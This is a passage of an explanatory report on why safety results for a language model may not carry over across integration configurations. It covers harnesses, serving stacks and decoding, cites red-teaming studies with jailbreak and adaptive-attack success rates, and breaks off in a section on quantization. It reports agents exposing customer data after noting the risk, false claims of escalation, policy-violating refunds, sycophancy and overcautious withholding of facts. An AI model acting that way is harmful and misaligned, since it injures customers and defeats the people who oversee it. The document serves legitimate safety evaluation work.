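# Evaluating one AI model across thousands of untested integration configurations

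## What a configuration is and why most go untested

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer is the organisation that trains and first releases it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model is then often used in products that other people, called integrators, build, such as a shop's support chat, a coding tool or a warehouse robot. Before release, the developer tests the model for unsafe behaviour in a few setups. Integrators run it in a great many others, and it is hard to know what anyone can conclude about its safety in those.

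A configuration is one complete setup in which a model runs: the computers that serve it, its settings, instructions and tools, the software around it, its surroundings and, for a robot, its body. Any part that can vary is a factor. Two products that use the same model but differ in one factor are two configurations.

### From the developer to a refund desk

An agent is a language model that can act as well as answer, and it acts through tool calls. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model emits text in a prescribed format that names an action, and another program carries the action out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, tools and instructions, and gives the example of an order-management agent with two tools, one for looking up an order and one for starting a refund. Suppose a shoe retailer builds this agent for customer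 service, using a model that a developer has trained and tested.

The serving stack is the set of chips, number formats, software and settings that run the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and return its output. It may change before the retailer writes any of its own code. The retailer can rent the model from the developer, rent it from a cloud company or, if the weights are public, run it on its own machines in a coarser number format that saves memory. The retailer also picks settings such as the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model reasons before it replies.

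The next part of a configuration is the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. OpenAI recommends a single template with blanks for the customer's name, length of membership and usual complaints. A retailer that follows this advice has a slightly different prompt for every customer, so even one product has many configurations.

The tools can also differ. The developer may have tested the model with a mock refund tool, whereas the retailer's tool moves money. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The count excludes private tools like the retailer's. Over the same period, the share of usage, estimated from downloads, that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65%. Action tools change something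 in the world instead of reading or analysing it.

All of this reaches the model through the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one assembles the text the model sees at each step, one executes the action the model requests and records the result, and one determines when to stop. Each can affect safety. For example, if the retailer's harness shortens long conversations to save space, it may drop the sentence in which the customer admitted to wearing the shoes for a month. An integrator seldom writes the whole harness. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) separates the inner harness, the code with its built-in prompt and tool descriptions, from the outer harness of files, settings and hooks that users add. The retailer would probably buy the inner harness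 and write the outer one, so an update to the inner harness would change the configuration without the retailer doing anything.

The retailer also decides what the agent remembers from earlier conversations, which filters screen incoming messages, and how large a refund must be before a person has to approve it. The configuration includes the agent's surroundings too, such as the order database, the returns policy, and the customers, some of whom are trying to cheat. For a robot, it would also include the body, with its cameras, joints and reach.

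Researchers studying one of these factors have to hold the others constant. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an experiment on the contents of an agent's memory, used the same short system prompt, the same two tools and a fresh session in every trial. The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, and neither tool accessed the network. These controls isolate the factor being studied, but they also produce a configuration that no integrator would sell.

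### Counting the configurations

Give the retailer's agent eight factors and allow each of them five values.

| Factor | Five possible values |
|---|---|
| Serving stack | developer's servers; cloud company A; cloud company B; own machines, full precision; own machines, reduced precision |
| Settings | five levels of reasoning effort |
| System prompt | five drafts of the instructions |
| Tools | order lookup; lookup and refunds; those two and store credit; those three and email; all four and a web browser |
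| Memory | none; past orders; past complaints; full past conversations; notes that the agent writes for itself |
| Harness | five products on the market |
| Filters and approvals | none; message filter; approval above $500; approval above $50; approval of every refund |
| Surroundings | shoes; electronics; groceries; travel; subscriptions |

Five options in each of eight rows give 5⁸, or 390,625, configurations, not counting differences in what customers type. Five is a low estimate for several rows, since a system prompt is free text and there are hundreds of thousands of public tools.

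Some of these combinations make no sense, since an agent that can only look up orders has no refunds to approve, but removing them still leaves many to test. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) began with 62,208 combinations of workflow, tools and token budgets, and 41,904 remained after they removed the invalid ones. They also calculated that a simple system of three agents has 8,640 structural configurations, and that a choice among 20 prompts raises the total above 100,000. Even the six harness options in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026), with three values each, give 729 combinations.

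A tester could change one factor at a time from a baseline, which needs only 33 configurations (the baseline plus four alternatives for each of eight factors), but this can miss interactions between factors. For example, *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* cites a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. A tester who had tried the harnesses with only one company's models would have picked a lower-scoring harness for the other's.

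Real test programmes cover only a tiny fraction of these configurations. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of whether the model or the harness causes task failures, scheduled 35,472 attempts for its main comparison. These covered three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, or 72 cells with about 490 attempts in each. At the same rate, the retailer's 390,625 configurations would take more than 190 million attempts. Standard benchmarks also cover few configurations, because each fixes most of the factors. A good score on the retail part of τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, shows only how a model performs in one simulated shop. According to *CAST* (2026), the test consists of 115 tasks, and the shop has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change records.

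### Who controls the factors, and what they publish

The developer's ignorance would matter less if integrators tested their own configurations and published the results, but the public record suggests that few do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Chinese developers, who run their own models, were the main exception. Most of the agents also shared a standard for connecting to tools, with 20 of the 30 supporting MCP. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

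Only four of the indexed agents had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's capabilities and safety tests) that covered the agent as well as the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Each comes from a company that also trains the model. No indexed agent that an integrator had built on another company's model had such a card, and the model developer's own tests are least informative about these agents.

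These figures measure disclosure. The researchers ran no tests and relied on public documents and corrections from companies, though only four in 30 companies sent substantive comments. A firm may test thoroughly and publish nothing, which leaves customers and regulators in much the same position as if it had not tested. Disclosure about the underlying models also seems to have worsened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

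The silence has a structural cause as well as reluctance. Businesses assemble their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, and Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot foresee every context of use, while the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour from within. Neither party therefore sees the whole configuration. The concentration on three families helps evaluators by leaving them only a handful of models to understand, but each of those models can still run in hundreds of thousands of configurations.

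### Failures and how often they happen

A safety claim needs a definition of failure and an oracle, which is the rule, person or grading model that decides whether a test passed or failed. Some failures need only a simple oracle. Under the retail policy in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a refund must go to the original method of payment or to a gift card already on the customer's file. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who paid for a tablet by gift card asks for the $989.70 refund to go to a Mastercard, and the agent agrees. A few lines of code can catch this by comparing the refund's destination with the order record.

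The agent's statements to the customer are harder to judge. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. A reply fails if it promises the money or falsely claims that the agent has passed the request to the finance department. In another task, the operator's instructions require that false claim, and the oracle fails any reply that makes it. An integrator with those instructions would have scored the same reply as a success. Two parties can therefore report different failure rates for the same configuration because they apply different oracles to the same transcripts.

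The failure rate of a configuration, *p*, is the probability that one use of the system in that configuration ends in a defined unsafe outcome. The rate across a whole market also depends on the operating profile, which is how often each configuration and input occurs in real use. If configuration *i* accounts for a share *wᵢ* of all use and fails at rate *pᵢ*, the overall rate is the sum of *wᵢpᵢ* over all configurations.

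A rarely used configuration can produce as many failures as a common one. Suppose 99% of a million conversations take place in a well-tested configuration that fails once in 10,000, and the other 1% in an untested one, with a web browser and no approval rule, that fails once in 100. The tested configuration produces 99 failures and the untested one produces 100. A list of what exists also doesn't show how often each item is used. Stein found that software development accounts for 67% of published agent tools and 90% of downloads, so a tester who sampled tools evenly from the catalogue would give too much weight to everything else.

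Exposure is the amount of use observed, counted in conversations, tasks, hours or miles. The unit should count the occasions on which the failure could happen. If customers ask for a refund in 20,000 of a million conversations, the model has a million chances to be rude but only 20,000 chances to send a refund to the wrong card.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that the retailer tests one configuration *n* times and sees no failure. The failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then one use passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability at 5%:

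(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Hence

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of that length with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. It also warns against calling a technique safe just because it has not yet harmed anyone.

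If a model completes 115 independent refund tasks without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/115, or 2.6%. A retailer with 10,000 refund requests a month could get that test result and still issue 260 bad refunds every month. Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 uses without a failure. Collecting that many in each of the 390,625 configurations would take about 11.7 billion uses.

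The bound also assumes conditions that tests often fail to meet. Running the same 115 tasks four times does not yield 460 independent uses, because an agent that handles a task well in one run will probably handle it well in the next. The test inputs have to resemble those of real use, which is hard to arrange for a developer who has never seen the retailer's customers. The oracle has to catch every failure, and if it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Most importantly, *p* is the failure rate of the configuration under test, so the bound does not limit the failure rate of any other configuration, however large *n* is.

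### Arguments about what nobody has tested

Any claim about an untested configuration is therefore an inference from evidence gathered elsewhere, and it needs a premise that connects that evidence to the configuration. The main kinds of argument differ in which premise they need.

- A result carries over to a new prompt, tool set or harness if the change does not affect the behaviour at issue.
- The same weights should behave alike on other servers, on other chips or in another robot's body.
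- If the model does no harm in the most powerful setup that testers can build, weaker setups should be safe as well.
- Most failures need only a few factors to coincide, so a covering array, a compact set of tests containing every small combination of values, should expose them.
- A random sample of configurations supports an estimate for the ones left out.
- Past traffic from real products, replayed through a new model before its release, can stand in for future use.
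- Monitoring in the field will reveal the failures that tests missed, early enough for someone to act.
- A long record of use with few failures puts a ceiling on the failure rate from then on.
- Experience from every deployed copy of a model adds up, provided that the copies do not all share one undiscovered fault.
- A developer can limit its claim to configurations that meet stated conditions of use, which leaves the testing of all others to somebody else, sometimes under a legal duty.

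## Whether a safety result holds when the prompt, tools or harness change

Carry-over is the holding of a safety result from one configuration in another that nobody has tested. It comes in degrees, so a claim of carry-over needs a margin. If a model fails at rate *p* in the tested configuration and at rate *q* in the untested one, its result carries over within a margin *d* when

*q* ≤ *p* + *d*

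The margin has to be set for each type of failure. Two percentage points is a small margin for a shop agent that is rude in 10% of its conversations. But an agent that sends one refund in 10,000 to the wrong card could start sending 201 in 10,000 and still be within that margin. Even when failure rates change between harnesses, the safer of two models in one harness may remain the safer in another, which is enough for an integrator who only has to choose between them.

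### Two views of where safety lies

In what may be called the model view, training puts safety into a model's weights, so every product that uses those weights inherits it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where they write that people find the assumption "so obvious that it is hardly ever explicitly stated". They infer that people hold it because companies attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, researchers try to make refusals harder to break, and policymakers look for an amount of training compute above which a model needs regulating. There is a reasonable argument for this view. Every product built on a model calls the same weights, and whatever the model learned about refusing is in those weights, so it ought to work under any prompt.

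Narayanan and Kapoor hold the system view, writing that, with a few exceptions, "AI safety questions cannot be asked and answered at the ...". Their main example is phishing email, which is ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. They also grant that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that it is important to train models to refuse such requests.

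*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 reply, objected to blanket statements on either side. He wrote that it "sometimes makes sense to perform safety interventions at the model level" and that other interventions belong in the system or in the context of deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model-level work useless, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest and is mostly about where to spend effort.

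The phishing argument would hold even if a model behaved identically in every configuration, because the same email is harmless in one campaign and harmful in another. A further claim is that behaviour itself changes with the configuration. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) build this into their definition of an agent as a model, a harness and an environment taken together. They point out that the harness determines which actions are possible, so a model that cannot write to files cannot corrupt one. Researchers can test whether behaviour changes by keeping the weights fixed, varying the rest of the configuration and counting failures.

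### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran such a test on the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench checks that a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The sycophancy results cover only five of the models because Gringras discarded answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and the main analysis covers 60,112 scored responses.

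In the baseline, the model received each question in a single direct call. Three harnesses, which Gringras calls scaffolds, changed how it reached an answer:

- ReAct lets the model reason, call a simple tool, read the result and go round again, up to five times.
- The critic harness has a second copy of the model review the answer for bias, sycophancy and error, after which the first copy may revise it once.
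- Map-reduce has the model split the task into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call (a worker), and combines the workers' answers in a final call.

| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct call (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

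Gringras had decided to count a harness as making no practical difference if its effect stayed within two points either way. ReAct and the critic stayed within that margin. Map-reduce fell well outside it, with one additional unsafe response for about every 14 questions.

These averages make ReAct and the critic look better than they should. Under the critic, GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points and Llama gained 3.8, so the average met the margin although half the models did not. The critic's effect also varied by benchmark. It cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, but raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points. ReAct had little chance to do harm because its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. A product with web search and a refund tool differs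 much more from a direct call to the model.

Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in the experiment, because Claude Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was also one of the models tested. With Opus excluded, the fall under map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points, which is still far too large to be chance. Excluding it also makes the small average effects of ReAct and the critic statistically insignificant.

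### A change in the model or a change in the test

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which mattered a great deal because a model usually left out the answer options when it split a question into sub-questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in none of the 150 inputs sent to the first worker, three of the 148 sent to the second and five of the 125 sent to the third. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call, which saw the options, had to match their answers to one of them.

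To see how much of the fall this explained, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions through five of the models.

| Model | Safe of 200, direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
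| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered 91% of its loss, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama recovered none. The missing options therefore account for nearly all of the loss in Opus and none of it in Llama. These percentages are rough because the repair also changed the wording of the workers' prompts.

Even harnesses with the same name can differ in such details. The software library LangChain has its own map-reduce, in which the workers also see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions, LangChain's version lowered DeepSeek's score by four points and Gringras's lowered it by 28.

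Answer format can change a score even when no harness is used. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, both with and without answer options.

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The ranking of the models also changed. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus came first in the open form, with 75.0% against 60.0%. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a grading model marked the open ones, so these gaps combine the effect of the format with the effect of the marking method. They do not show that a model becomes less biased when the options are removed.

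A lower score in a new configuration can therefore mean that the model behaves worse, or that the test no longer measures the same thing. To tell these apart, a tester can read the text that reached the model, restore whatever went missing, and score the same responses with a second method. Gringras's own work shows why each step is needed. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five secondary findings, including an apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek that the grading model scored as a rise of 3.6. In a side test of commercial agent software, a scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, which produced a 48-point gap between two products. The gap shrank to 15 points after Gringras corrected the program.

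Another experiment changed only how insistently the instructions told the model to check for bias. Six models answered 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls. With the mildest wording, every model's accuracy stayed within four points of its accuracy when answering directly. The most insistent wording lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models' behaviour did change, with "unknown" responses rising from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions whose passage gave the answer, but the models did not become more prejudiced. An integrator who adds a stern warning about bias may therefore get an agent that won't report facts stated plainly in a customer's file. A similar warning about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by 18.7 points for Llama, so the effect of strict wording depends on the task.

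An effect that counts as an artefact in a benchmark can be a hazard in a product. Suppose the shoe retailer's harness splits a refund request into sub-questions and drops the rule against refunding worn shoes. The model's weights are unchanged and it answers each sub-question sensibly, but the shop still refunds a worn pair. Gringras makes much the same point, calling the fall under map-reduce "operationally real" but not treating it as a loss of alignment in the model.

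### How 0.5% of the variance can conceal large shifts

Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of harness 0.5%. The low figure for harnesses does not show that they hardly matter or that results must carry over from one to another.

The average safe rate over the four configurations is 73.65%, so a pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of 0.7365 × 0.2635, or 0.194. The four configuration averages lie 2.25, 1.45, 1.35 and −5.05 points from the overall average, and the mean of their squares is about 0.00086. The choice of configuration therefore accounts for only about 0.44% of the variance (0.00086 / 0.194), even though one harness adds an unsafe response for every 14 questions. Most of the variation comes from differences between questions. The benchmark accounts for a larger share, mostly because some benchmarks are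 harder than others. In direct calls, the models gave safe answers to 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions. This difference in difficulty doesn't show whether either result would hold in another harness.

Opposite shifts in different models also cancel in an average. On the same 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Opus's rate of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models moved by only 0.4 points, so an integrator who relied on it would have misjudged the effect on both Opus and Llama.

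The reason may be how the models divided up the task. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases, and Llama's did in 25.8%. When Opus mentioned them, it gave an independent answer 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it did not. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions in the two groups differ, so the mentions are only a possible cause.

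An average can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On a control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce moved the average by 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The widest spread for one model on one benchmark was 47.5 points, between DeepSeek's best and worst configurations on TruthfulQA.

Gringras then tested whether a single overall safety score would be reliable, using a measure called a generalizability coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the spread in the models' average scores comes from differences between the models that would persist with other harnesses and benchmarks. The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With only five models, the interval is too wide to show whether the score is worthless or very good. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. Most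 of the instability comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. The coefficient is therefore a reason not to average bias, truthfulness and sycophancy into one number, but it provides little evidence about harnesses.

### Agents under attack

The models Gringras tested answered questions, but an integrator's agent may also take actions, and some people will try to misdirect it, either directly or through documents it reads. Several studies from the second half of 2026 ran the same weights in different harnesses and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a model does the harmful thing asked of it.

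Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with each model alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They counted a plain request as successful if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests. The rate was also 2% in the STELLA harness, but it was 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent.

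An adaptive attack, which adjusts to the model's earlier replies, produced wider gaps in the newer models. It succeeded on 1 of 50 requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38% to 60% of requests when the model was in a harness. By the 95% standard used for clean records, one success in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, so the small sample does not explain the difference.

The evidence that a harness's tools make a model less safe is weak. Switching off the external tools in STELLA changed GPT-5.5's attack success rate from 54% to 52%, and switching off the tools in Biomni raised it from 56% to 60%. Lee and colleagues could not identify which part of a harness is responsible, because prompts, memory and tools are hard to separate without breaking the agent. Changes in ability do not predict the loss of safety. ChemToolAgent improved GPT-5.2's score on a hard science test and DrugAgent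 more than halved it, yet both made the model more compliant with harmful requests.

A low attack success rate may also mean that an agent is too incompetent to do harm. To account for this, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin. A task counted towards a model's score only if the model completed the twin in all four runs, and it counted as a failure if any of four risky runs caused harm. Programs checked the resulting files, logs and records, so the scores did not depend on what the agent said about its work.

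The study tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. The model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of the eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It completed 96.2% of the matched harmless tasks in both harnesses, so competence does not explain the difference.

Some harness instructions may contribute to harm. Unlike Mini-SWE-agent, Codex tells the model to keep going until it has resolved the request. In one Codex run, the model Kimi-K3 noted that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness's settings did not allow it to ask for confirmation, and made the change. In another run with the same instructions it stopped, so the wording at most makes harm more likely. Feng and colleagues had also switched off the approval checks in Codex and Claude Code, so their figures describe agents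 working without supervision.

General-purpose agents show similar gaps. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran 128 cases three times each in 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses. GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of 54.7% in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. A model graded the outcomes and agreed with rule-based checks in 89.7% of a sample, so each figure may be off by several points, but grading error is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

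How much the harness matters relative to the model varies between studies. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored how early an agent stops an attack that persists across sessions, from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex, although GLM-5.3's results would suggest that Codex is the less safe of the two. Within Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model.

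### Harnesses that made a model safer

Changing the harness can also lower the failure rate. In the chemistry study, the adaptive attack succeeded on 56% of requests when GPT-5.2 ran on its own and on 36% when it ran in the CACTUS harness. But the same harness raised the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 from 2% to 60%. A developer who had tested CACTUS only with GPT-5.2 might have recommended it as a safeguard.

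A harness that lowers the attack success rate sometimes also reduces the useful work an agent does. Bisconti and colleagues tested agents on long office tasks in which a risky request follows several harmless ones. With a Codex harness, GPT-5.3's attack success rate was only 3.8%, but the harness also suppressed harmless actions. Bai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a lower attack success rate in Nanobot than in OpenClaw (37.3% versus 54.0%), but also completed a smaller share of legitimate tasks (80.0% versus 94.5%).

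GLM-5.2 is the more encouraging case. It completed 92.9% of the legitimate tasks in Nanobot and 95.3% in OpenClaw, where its attack success rate was less than a quarter as high. Bai and colleagues suggest that the attack rates differ because some harnesses show the model more clearly where text came from and who authorised an action. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, integrators could copy the clearer design.

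### Which results carried over, and how far

Some results on plain requests changed little when a harness was added. GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to no more than 4% of the plain chemistry requests, either without a harness or in any of the five harnesses. Under the adaptive attack, its rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% in the harnesses. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed this increase, even after testing all six configurations.

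Among agents that act, a model's failure rate often stayed roughly the same when the harness changed. In figures published by Feng and colleagues, the gap between a model's best and worst harness is under 15 percentage points for ten of the 11 models, and the median gap is 8.7. Within a single harness, Mini-SWE-agent, failure rates ranged from 19.8% to 97.7% across models. This is the best evidence for the model view, since knowing the model narrows the range of likely failure rates a good deal even when the harness is new. In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20.5% of the time in a basic harness and 24.4% in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed 92.9% of the time in the basic harness and remained highly vulnerable in two others. But GLM-5.3's gap of nearly 49 points between its best and worst harness shows that an integrator cannot count on the usual pattern.

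The models' safety rankings were only partly stable across harnesses. Of the four models that Bai and colleagues ran in all three harnesses, Kimi K2.6 always had the highest attack success rate, though by only 0.2 points in Hermes, and MiniMax M3 was always among the two safest. GLM-5.2 was third safest in OpenClaw but safest in Nanobot. Attacks on an agent's initial settings and permissions had the highest average success rate in all three harnesses.

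A gap of ten or fifteen points is tolerable when shortlisting models, but too large for a retailer that needs fewer than one refund in 10,000 to go wrong. None of these studies had enough runs to measure a rate that low, so the retailer would have to test its own combination of model, prompt, tools and harness, and retest it when any of them changes.

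## Whether the same weights behave the same on other servers, chips and robots

Moving a model to another server changes the configuration, even if the integrator keeps the same prompt, tools and harness. Suppose the shoe retailer switches from the developer's service to a cheaper provider that offers a model of the same name. The developer's test results may still apply if both services run the same model, but "the same model" can mean identical weights, identical outputs, or outputs drawn from the same probability distribution.

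### What counts as the same model

The same weights can behave very differently on different servers. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI has published, on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. On a set of 4,000 requests, this deployment made 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own service made 1,286. Fixes to the surrounding software later raised the deployment's count to 1,007, with no change to the weights.

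Requiring identical outputs is too strict a test of whether two servers run the same model, because a single server can give different replies to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 copies of one request to a standard vLLM server produced 80 different replies.

The remaining definition allows for random variation in replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) treats two services as equivalent if and only if their replies have the same distribution for every prompt. A provider that runs the right weights but adds its own system prompt is a hard case, because the added prompt changes the distribution of replies. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests based on reply text wrongly flag this as a model substitution. The retailer would still want to know about the hidden prompt, since it changes the configuration.

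A safety claim requires the new server's failure rate to stay within the chosen margin of the old server's, which is a different condition from all three. Two servers can meet it even if they word every reply differently, and they can fail it despite being almost indistinguishable in ordinary conversation if they differ on the few requests that matter.

### How a server changes a reply

A model computes its output by adding up long lists of numbers, and the number format limits how precisely a chip can store each one. The common format BF16 keeps seven bits for the fraction, so the numbers it can store between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives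 a sum that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that result also gives a sum that rounds back to 1. The more precise format FP32 gives the same answer in either order.

The order of addition depends partly on other customers' requests, because a server groups requests into batches and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this the largest source of variation between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics chip repeats the same matrix multiplication bit for bit, so the variation comes from changes in traffic, not from randomness in the chip. When engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order at any batch size, the 80 different replies became one.

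These tiny errors matter when two words are nearly tied. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and under greedy decoding the server always picks the most probable one. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from that word on.

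Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models in 12 setups, combining two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. That test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The experiment covered mathematics and coding, so it does not show that safety failure rates vary by similar amounts.

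A fault in the chat template can do far more damage than rounding. The template turns a conversation into one string of text, with markers between the turns. In the Kimi K2 case, vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the list's code into the prompt. vLLM's parser also discarded usable tool calls because they had labels like "search:2" instead of the longer form it required. Moonshot's own service corrects such labels in the conversation history before they reach the model.

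Decoding settings determine how the server picks a token from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature. At zero, the server takes the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, depending on the model, 5% to 12% of harmful prompts switched between refusal and compliance across repeated runs at temperature zero, and 12% to 24% did at temperature one. Some of these apparent switches were errors by the grading model.

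A switch on one prompt is weak evidence of a change in the failure rate, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports early signs that batching affects safety, but its final claim is narrow and limited to particular models. Ordinary rounding noise therefore looks like a minor hazard on present evidence, though nobody has measured its effect on failures as rare as one in 10,000.

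### What compressing the weights does to refusals

Providers often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals, using the same prompts for both and registering the main tests in advance.

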